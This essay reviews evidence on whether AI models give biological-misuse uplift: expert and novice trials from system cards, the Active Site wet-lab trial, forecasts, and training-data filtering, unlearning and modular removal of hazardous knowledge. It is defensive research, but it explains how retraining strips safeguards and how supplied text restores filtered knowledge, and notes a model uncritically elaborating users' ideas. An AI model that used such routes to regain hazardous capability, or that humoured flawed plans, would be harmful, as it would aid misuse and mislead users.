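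In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people with only the internet, but even the best protocol had two fatal mistakes. In five runs where the model worked alone as an agent, it averaged 4.0 mistakes, so the biologists added little or nothing.

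An average of 4.3 mistakes means a typical protocol passed about 76% of the 18 checks. If mistakes were independent, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would pass them all (0.76¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%). Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Under the same assumption, an average of 1.8 would leave about 15% of protocols with no fatal mistakes (0.9¹⁸).

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with similar training to use Mythos Preview to design a catastrophic scenario. The graders judged no plan both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. In a separate exercise, specialists could produce largely feasible scenarios with the model. They valued its ability to combine weeks of reading from several fields in one session. That kind of help would lower Sandbrink's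 communal barrier. Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may simply not recognise errors outside their own field.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, gave a stronger sign that AI can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The pairs spent 16 hours on work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No pair worked without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with Mythos 5 having closed the gap between generalists and specialists,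 but it does not show that generalists do better.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists noticed some technical problems that the model missed. All the participants in both exercises had a doctorate in biology or experience with language models, so they were much better equipped than an ordinary novice.

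Teams without the relevant expertise did less well on harmful scenarios. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all their plans had critical gaps. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its STEM fellows to try a similar task, and graders rated their plans marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions. Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into the plan.

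Outside commentators want stronger tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological) recommends that Anthropic run larger human trials and work with independent assessors. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, criticizes the tests of whether models can help experts for drifting towards "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, so it has less reason to keep testing novices. As a result, the best controlled evidence about novices still comes from studies of models released in 2025.

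## Does that help carry over to laboratory work?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with chatbots from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish a set of core tasks than novices with only the internet, though they got further through most of the tasks. Models of the same generation had made novices in Scale AI's study far more accurate on written biology questions, so most of that benefit did not carry over to laboratory work. A reanalysis in November 2026 suggests that bad advice from the models was part of the reason.

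### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, an American non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Each group could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

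Participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site used low-risk materials and designed the tasks to be unconnected. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA.

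Active Site gave the participants goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without safety classifiers. GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and a shorter account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, give these success rates:

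| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main measure, which compares five people with four. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The P value there was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and they checked only for a benefit.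 Both choices make a low P value easier to reach.

The trial could have missed a real effect on the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They later calculated that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. In this model, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still gives a rough upper limit, since a tripling of success rates would be hard to reconcile with that interval.

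### Ahead on the steps, level at the finish

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At each step except the last one in cloning, more of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. (Active Site's shorter account lists 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.) It seems odd that the AI group could lead on almost every step and still have no more finishers.

AI could help many novices start a laboratory task and find a method, but do little about the step that stops most of them. Suppose two groups of 100 hikers set out for a summit above a cliff, and only one group has a good map. With the map, 60 hikers reach the foot of the cliff, and without it 40 do. But each group has only ten people who can climb the cliff, and all ten reach it. The group with the map has more people at every signpost, yet ten people from each group reach the summit.

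The lead on 21 steps is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group with more people who get started will tend to stay ahead. To account for this, the researchers compared how far each person got in each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. They had also registered one intermediate milestone per task in advance, and the AI group was slightly behind on the milestone for virus production.

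Chance matters much more for the number of people who finished the core tasks. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so finishing meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% of the control group (0.18 × 0.12) and 3% of the AI group (0.16 × 0.18) would have done both. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the same few people tended to succeed at both. The main result therefore depends on a handful of unusually able or persistent people in each group, and one more finisher in the AI group would have made it a tie.

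Finishing all three tasks was not the same as building a virus. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to use the product of one task in the next. A real project would require this, and more people would fail along the way. However, five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no help beyond the internet.

### How the novices used the models

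People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits Sandbrink's expectation that chatbots would do little for physical skills, which people can learn more easily by watching someone else. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were helping them less, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

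About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have been the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. One of the trial's senior researchers argues in an essay for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that such trials could underestimate what models can do because many people are slow to learn how to use them. But the trial does not show that more use would have helped, since participants who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

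### Where the cloning task went wrong

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had failed. They concentrated on cloning because it begins with a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer, where a chatbot should have been most likely to help. In that stage, participants had to select compatible items from a supplied collection and choose a way to join them.

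The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as selecting the right items. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task at the bench, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested other items along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

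Many of these people had every item they needed, plus some they didn't, but could not tell which belonged together. The original count measured only whether people had the right items, not what they did with them, so it missed this failure of assembly.

The 41% is an upper limit because the 29 people were not a random sample. They were probably more careful than the others, or better at questioning a chatbot, and the same qualities would help them in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory even with the right plan. If all 31 had still failed, the AI group would have had the same 12 successes. If they had succeeded as often as the 29, it would have had about 25. Correcting every planning mistake would therefore have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to at most about 32%.

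Even on the most generous reading, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so bad advice does not explain every failure. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether the chatbots made people's plans better or worse than a search engine would have.

In the transcripts, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more to novices, who often do not know what an expert would include in a question. Both improvements make it likely that a new trial would find more uplift. But fixing one weak step mainly helps people who can already manage the rest, as the earlier calculation of step reliability showed.

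### Two smaller sets of trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein over about three days. None had experience of this kind of work. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024, and the other five had only the internet.

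Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the group without AI, but the results it describes for each attempt add up to only two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates in both groups are probably too high.

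The pilot is more useful for the problems the researchers observed. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could take in and produce video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. That problem seemed to disappear with o1, but o1's long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should record where and how people go wrong, because they will rarely be large enough to give statistically significant results.

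The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reached a more alarming conclusion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presents the results of two years of testing, so they describe models from 2025 or earlier. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were significantly more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments.

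The institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Although the institute used a laboratory to test it, this result is about writing a protocol, so it belongs with the planning trials more than with Active Site's trial. The claim that novices can succeed with a model is also hard to interpret without a success rate for people who had no model, since some of Active Site's novices succeeded without one. Active Site's researchers list the institute's work among earlier laboratory studies that were small, short or both.

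### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before it was known. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

| Median forecast of core-task success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
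|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with only 17 of them, the difference between them and the other forecasters could be partly luck. Overall, the forecasts were much closer for the control group than for the AI group. The forecasters' main mistake was expecting AI to more than double the success rate.

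Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median forecast would rise to 0.7%. So they treated the trial as relevant to the danger, but a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise their estimate of the risk less than fivefold.

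### Is tacit knowledge a strong barrier?

Some readers thought the Active Site result confirmed that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Others thought it showed only that mid-2025 models were not good enough. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND in 2025, had also warned against relying on tacit knowledge in safety assessments.

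Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques are the easiest, taking days with supervision or weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier to novices, but they say that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems.

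Most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so the numbers are better evidence that people can learn these skills than that someone could learn them alone. The claim about the simplest route matters most, but outsiders cannot easily check it because publishing the details would be hazardous. If a dangerous result requires skills from the hard end of the scale, the poor record of state weapons programmes is the better guide.

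The trial provides some evidence for each side. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on seeing whether cells look healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it. Cloning involves more planning on a computer, and the researchers had expected AI to raise its success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. Both groups' success rates were below 20%, partly because so many people in the AI group had an unworkable plan. On the other side, virus production also went much worse than the researchers expected, and most people with a workable cloning plan still failed in the lab.

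The trial was also short, at 156 hours, or about four full working weeks. Jia and colleagues expect an unsupervised novice to need weeks to months to carry out a whole procedure reliably. Success rates would therefore be low after four weeks whether the barrier lasts a few months or many years. Following the same novices for longer would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Novices or people with some training

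Another objection is that the trial studied the wrong people. Past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Somebody with a biology degree may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, and can often tell when a chatbot is wrong. A trained biologist might well have noticed the planning mistakes that ruined many of the cloning attempts.

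The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million would try to kill on a massive scale, that would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. The two groups would be equally dangerous only if an attacker with a doctorate were 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible while a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but it becomes less plausible as models improve and that chance rises.

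Another reason to study trained people as well as novices is that they can make good use of a better model as soon as it appears, so a trial with them would give earlier warning. If a developer waited for novices to succeed, people with partial training might already have been getting dangerous help for some time. Active Site's trial provides little evidence on this because everyone in it was close to a beginner. Among these participants, prior biology experience did not significantly change how much AI helped with cell culture.

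Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. One way around this is to test each expert with and without AI, as Scale AI did with its ten non-STEM novices. According to the METR essay, it's also harder to recruit experts, define success in original research and oversee such work safely. The essay urges researchers to start testing designs now.

### Waiting for a trial of 2026 models

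As of early December 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested people working with models from this year. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding about newer models concerns the advice those models give, and involved no new participants in the laboratory. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI notes that everyday laboratory work involves many failed experiments and ambiguous images, which earlier tests may miss. An agent that reads such images well could help a novice recognise common failures, but because the tasks test agents alone, they cannot show whether a novice would think to upload an image.

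New models come out faster than trials can test them. Companies released four new leading models while Active Site was running its trial, and the results came out about six months after the trial ended. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR describes skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money and proposes running a new trial every six months.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters gave these answers before the reanalysis showed how much the older models' bad advice had contributed. A repeat of the same size would very likely detect a rise to 25%, but it could not test the 7% forecast closely. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could put the result anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

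## Can filtering training documents keep a capability out of a model?

Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data so that the model is less able to help a novice. In experiments published since August 2025, filtering clearly reduced what models knew about a technical field, and the lost knowledge was hard to restore. But filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a highly capable model can work out the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

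### How a filter sorts documents

Suppose a developer wants to keep knowledge of beekeeping out of a model. The training data contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. A first step that takes little computation is to flag every document containing at least two keywords from a list such as "hive", "queen" and "comb". This catches most pages about beekeeping, along with some unrelated pages that happen to use two of the words. The flagged documents then go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be about beekeeping. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

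Lowering the threshold catches more beekeeping manuals but also removes more harmless documents that look similar, such as articles on wasps or orchards. Engineers describe this trade-off using recall, the share of beekeeping documents that the filter catches, and precision, the share of caught documents that are about beekeeping.

Even a filter with high recall can miss many documents. If 1% of 410 million documents are about beekeeping, a filter that catches 98% of them still misses about 82,000. The filter also scores each document separately, so no sensible threshold will remove a guide to joinery, which has nothing to do with bees but would be useful to a beekeeper who builds hives.

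### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The most detailed public test comes from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructional text.

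The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological threats. They measured that knowledge with the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but that the benchmark's designers considered harmless in itself.

The keyword list had 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 scientific papers. About 92% of the web documents passed this step and needed no further checks. On a set of labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of those on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. A classifier could then check the flagged documents. The researchers set its threshold at about 0.01, so it removed any document it rated at least about 1% likely to be on the subject. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing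 needed for training.

One model was trained with keyword filtering throughout, which removed 8.4% of documents from the first part of training and 9.4% from the last. Another had the same filtering in the first part but used both filtering steps in the last, which removed only 5.0% of the documents there. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, with a classifier in the last part |
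|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the WMDP questions. On the multiple-choice version, the better of the two filtered models beat guessing by half as much as the unfiltered model did. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, which makes clever guessing harder, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Filtering hardly changed their general abilities.

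Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues also measured how well the filtering withstood retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores, but it quickly disabled the safeguards added after training. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that the other safeguards had only suppressed it.

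The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much. Someone who can run a hundred steps of retraining can probably run thousands more. The researchers think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then had a language model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them.

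The researchers note that a model with a search tool may give limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. That is a fair point if a single page contains the answer, but it is less reassuring if the answer is spread over twenty papers in several fields, because the model would then do the part novices find hardest, which is finding and combining them.

A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models worse at using the summaries. It therefore complements filtering, which does not stop a model from using information supplied to it. But none of the combinations tested withstood both retraining and supplied information.

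### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Researchers at Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They first compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best but was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate.

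Chen and colleagues also tried using both classifiers, with Sonnet as a second check. Surprisingly, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones they had used to compare the classifiers. A classifier's accuracy on sample documents can therefore be a poor guide to what the filtered model will know.

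Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of science, code or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing: (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) is about a third. If we assume that each model picked one of the four options at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. Because the unfiltered model could answer so few, the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model.

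Developers publish few details about the filters they use. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies avoid revealing how they pre-train their models, because of competition and copyright concerns.

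### Filtering word by word

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but it picked up some basic French because a few of them quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried filtering individual tokens. They tested this on a harmless subject, removing medicine while trying to keep biology. An article about growing vegetables in water might lose only its remark about food poisoning. In one version, the filtered words stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

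The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they replaced medical tokens in the training text with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Filtering tokens made models slightly worse at biology but had no effect on more distant subjects. Retraining the largest filtered model to match an unfiltered one took 13 times as much text as retraining a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

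Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds words related to medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove the words that make a model better at medicine. The two sets do not always match, and some influential words may pass because nobody can easily trace their effect. This weakness matters a great deal for capabilities assembled from harmless knowledge. Filtering smaller units makes removal more precise but still depends on recognising what each unit is about.

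### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who have good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers. With filtering, a developer who wants one model with virology and another without it has to train both. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead reserved a small part of a model for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as being about that subject changes only the reserved part. Text that is clearly about something else trains the rest of the model while the reserved part is off. Text without a clear label can change both parts. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero to remove what it learned.

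When a classifier misses some documents, this method works better than filtering. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In one test, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled, and then tried to remove the model's ability in Spanish. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

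They also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as for a strictly filtered model. A model that had gone through unlearning instead needed 13 million. Their method made training on other subjects about 5% less efficient.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each subject. The layer's output is

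*h*_out = Σ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*_in),

where *h*_in is the input, *E*ᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. One training run therefore gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. At seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering out its subject.

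When only half of the training data had labels, the modules worked much better than filtering. The filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the model with its modules off was only as good as one 60% of the way through. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for models already divided into specialised parts, called experts. The method freezes the parts used for all text and trains hazardous knowledge into a few experts, which a developer can then remove.

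These methods still need a subject that somebody can label. In the beekeeping example, joinery would stay in the core because people need it for many other things. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Anthropic had not used the modules in any of its production models when it published this.

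### Unlearning

Unlearning alters a model that has already learned the unwanted knowledge. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but in every experiment above that compared unlearning with filtering, the knowledge was easier to restore after unlearning.

When an unlearned fact comes back, it is hard to tell whether the model inferred it or had stored it all along. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by giving models back some of the deleted facts and asking about others that nobody could infer from them. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

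Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made a broader objection in *UnUnlearning*, which would apply even if a method deleted knowledge perfectly. Suppose a model knows about horses and stripes but has never read about zebras. If a user describes a zebra as a wild horse with black and white stripes, the model can answer many questions about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers would still have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Their argument was mainly conceptual, but the *Deep Ignorance* test with supplied summaries supports it, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

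Filtering can still help even though developers need classifiers anyway, because nobody can force the users of an open-weight model to run a classifier. Rathi and Radford also argue that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to do much more of its reasoning in writing, which would give classifiers more to detect.

### Access tiers for biological data

Some models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of prose. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The level depends on how much training a model on that type of data is expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities, and higher levels have stricter technical controls. The proposal also covers the governance of new data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for such controls in the *Science* article *Biological data governance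 in an age of AI*.

Restricting new data can keep it from every developer, which filtering one company's copy of the internet cannot do. Restriction is likely to work best for facts that people can learn only by experiment, because these are the hardest to infer.

But someone still has to predict what a dataset could help a model do. In an interview with Lawfare, Bloomfield discussed how hard it is to classify data by capability rather than by pathogen. A list of dangerous organisms would be easier to apply, but it would miss data on harmless organisms from which a model could learn the same general principle. Strict controls could also slow research during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data quickly.

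### Must filtering fail?

The strongest argument against filtering is that scientific facts are so closely connected that the remaining text will still imply the ones removed. A good enough model, the argument goes, will infer the missing facts, just as GPT-3.5 identified disguised cities from their distances to other cities. This defeats a filter only if the remaining text contains enough hints, the model makes the inference without training data arranged to encourage it, and the answer is reliable enough to use.

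In the successful experiments on inference, researchers supplied thousands of hints about each simple fact. Filtering experiments are closer to the real problem because they remove a whole technical field from ordinary text. The filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained scored around chance on medical exams, even though their training data still included plenty of biology. Filtering would have had little effect if models could easily rebuild a field from neighbouring subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size, both in their experiment and in the one by Roland and colleagues.

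So filtering can work, at least for models of this size. The evidence is much weaker for the best current models, because the largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and the tests mostly measured what models could answer or predict directly, without written reasoning. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from search results or from a few documents that the filter missed. Such models might also become better at drawing inferences.

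Deleting a fact from a model is not enough if the remaining facts imply it, even in something as simple as a family tree. If a developer deletes the name of Ana's grandmother, but the model still knows who Ana's mother is and who that woman's mother is, those two facts imply the deleted one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that current unlearning methods either left enough facts to deduce the deleted one or removed too many unrelated facts. But the study measured whether the remaining facts implied the answer, which is easier to establish than whether a model would find it. The two-hop experiments showed that a model can fail to give a deducible fact when it answers directly.

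### An experiment to join the two lines of work

To test whether inference can undo filtering, researchers could remove a harmless field, such as beekeeping, from ordinary training data and check which of its facts the model can still produce. They would first list several hundred beekeeping facts and sort them into two groups. Some can be inferred from knowledge of other subjects. For example, if honeybees stay active in winter, live on what they gather from flowers and can't find flowers in the cold, a colony must need a store of food. Others have to be observed, such as the fact that a queen takes about 16 days to develop from an egg.

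Researchers would then train three models: one on all the data, one on everything except beekeeping documents, and one on data that also leaves out the hints about beekeeping in other subjects. If the second model did better than the third on beekeeping facts that can be deduced from the hints, but no better on other beekeeping facts, it would probably have inferred the deducible ones. If either filtered model could state how long a queen takes to develop, which can't be deduced from the hints, the filter would probably have missed some documents.

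Repeating this with larger models and fewer hints would show how quickly inference improves. Each model should answer with and without written reasoning. The researchers should also ask for a plan for a new hive's first year, because a model might recover many facts and still be unable to combine them. All the pre-training for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, so a government institute or an AI company could afford an experiment of that size, though repeating it on a leading model would cost far more.

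### What WMDP leaves out

Such a plan would test something that WMDP does not. The benchmark is useful for measuring whether a filter has removed facts, but it has flaws even for that purpose. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For 405 of the 1,273 questions, three language models all chose the right answer without seeing the question. The main results leave out those 405 because the unfiltered model got 73% of them right, compared with 43% of the rest.

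The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, which often raised the models' WMDP scores. The false documents could not have taught them the right answers, but may have made them familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Even without these shortcuts, each question tests one piece of knowledge and lists the right answer among the options. Someone assembling a capability has to work out which pieces matter, find them, put them in order and notice mistakes. A quiz about separate items might not have revealed the planning mistakes that novices made in Active Site's cloning task.

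A lower WMDP score could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a filter. If a search tool can easily supply the missing facts, the model may be just as useful for assembly as before. If one missing fact ruins the plan and the user doesn't know to look for it, the filter may be more effective than the score suggests. The models tested so far are too weak to show which is more common. On the same know-or-guess assumption as before, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered about 24% of the harder multiple-choice questions without guessing, and the better filtered one about 12%, so neither could have put together anything demanding.

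Rathi and Radford also want better tests, because existing ones either measure knowledge more than capability or require abilities that only large models have. One option is to give a strong filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same library and the same long task in a harmless field, then compare the finished work. If the two did equally well, the filter would have removed only knowledge that a user with a library could restore.

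## What do classifiers and refusals miss when they judge one request at a time?

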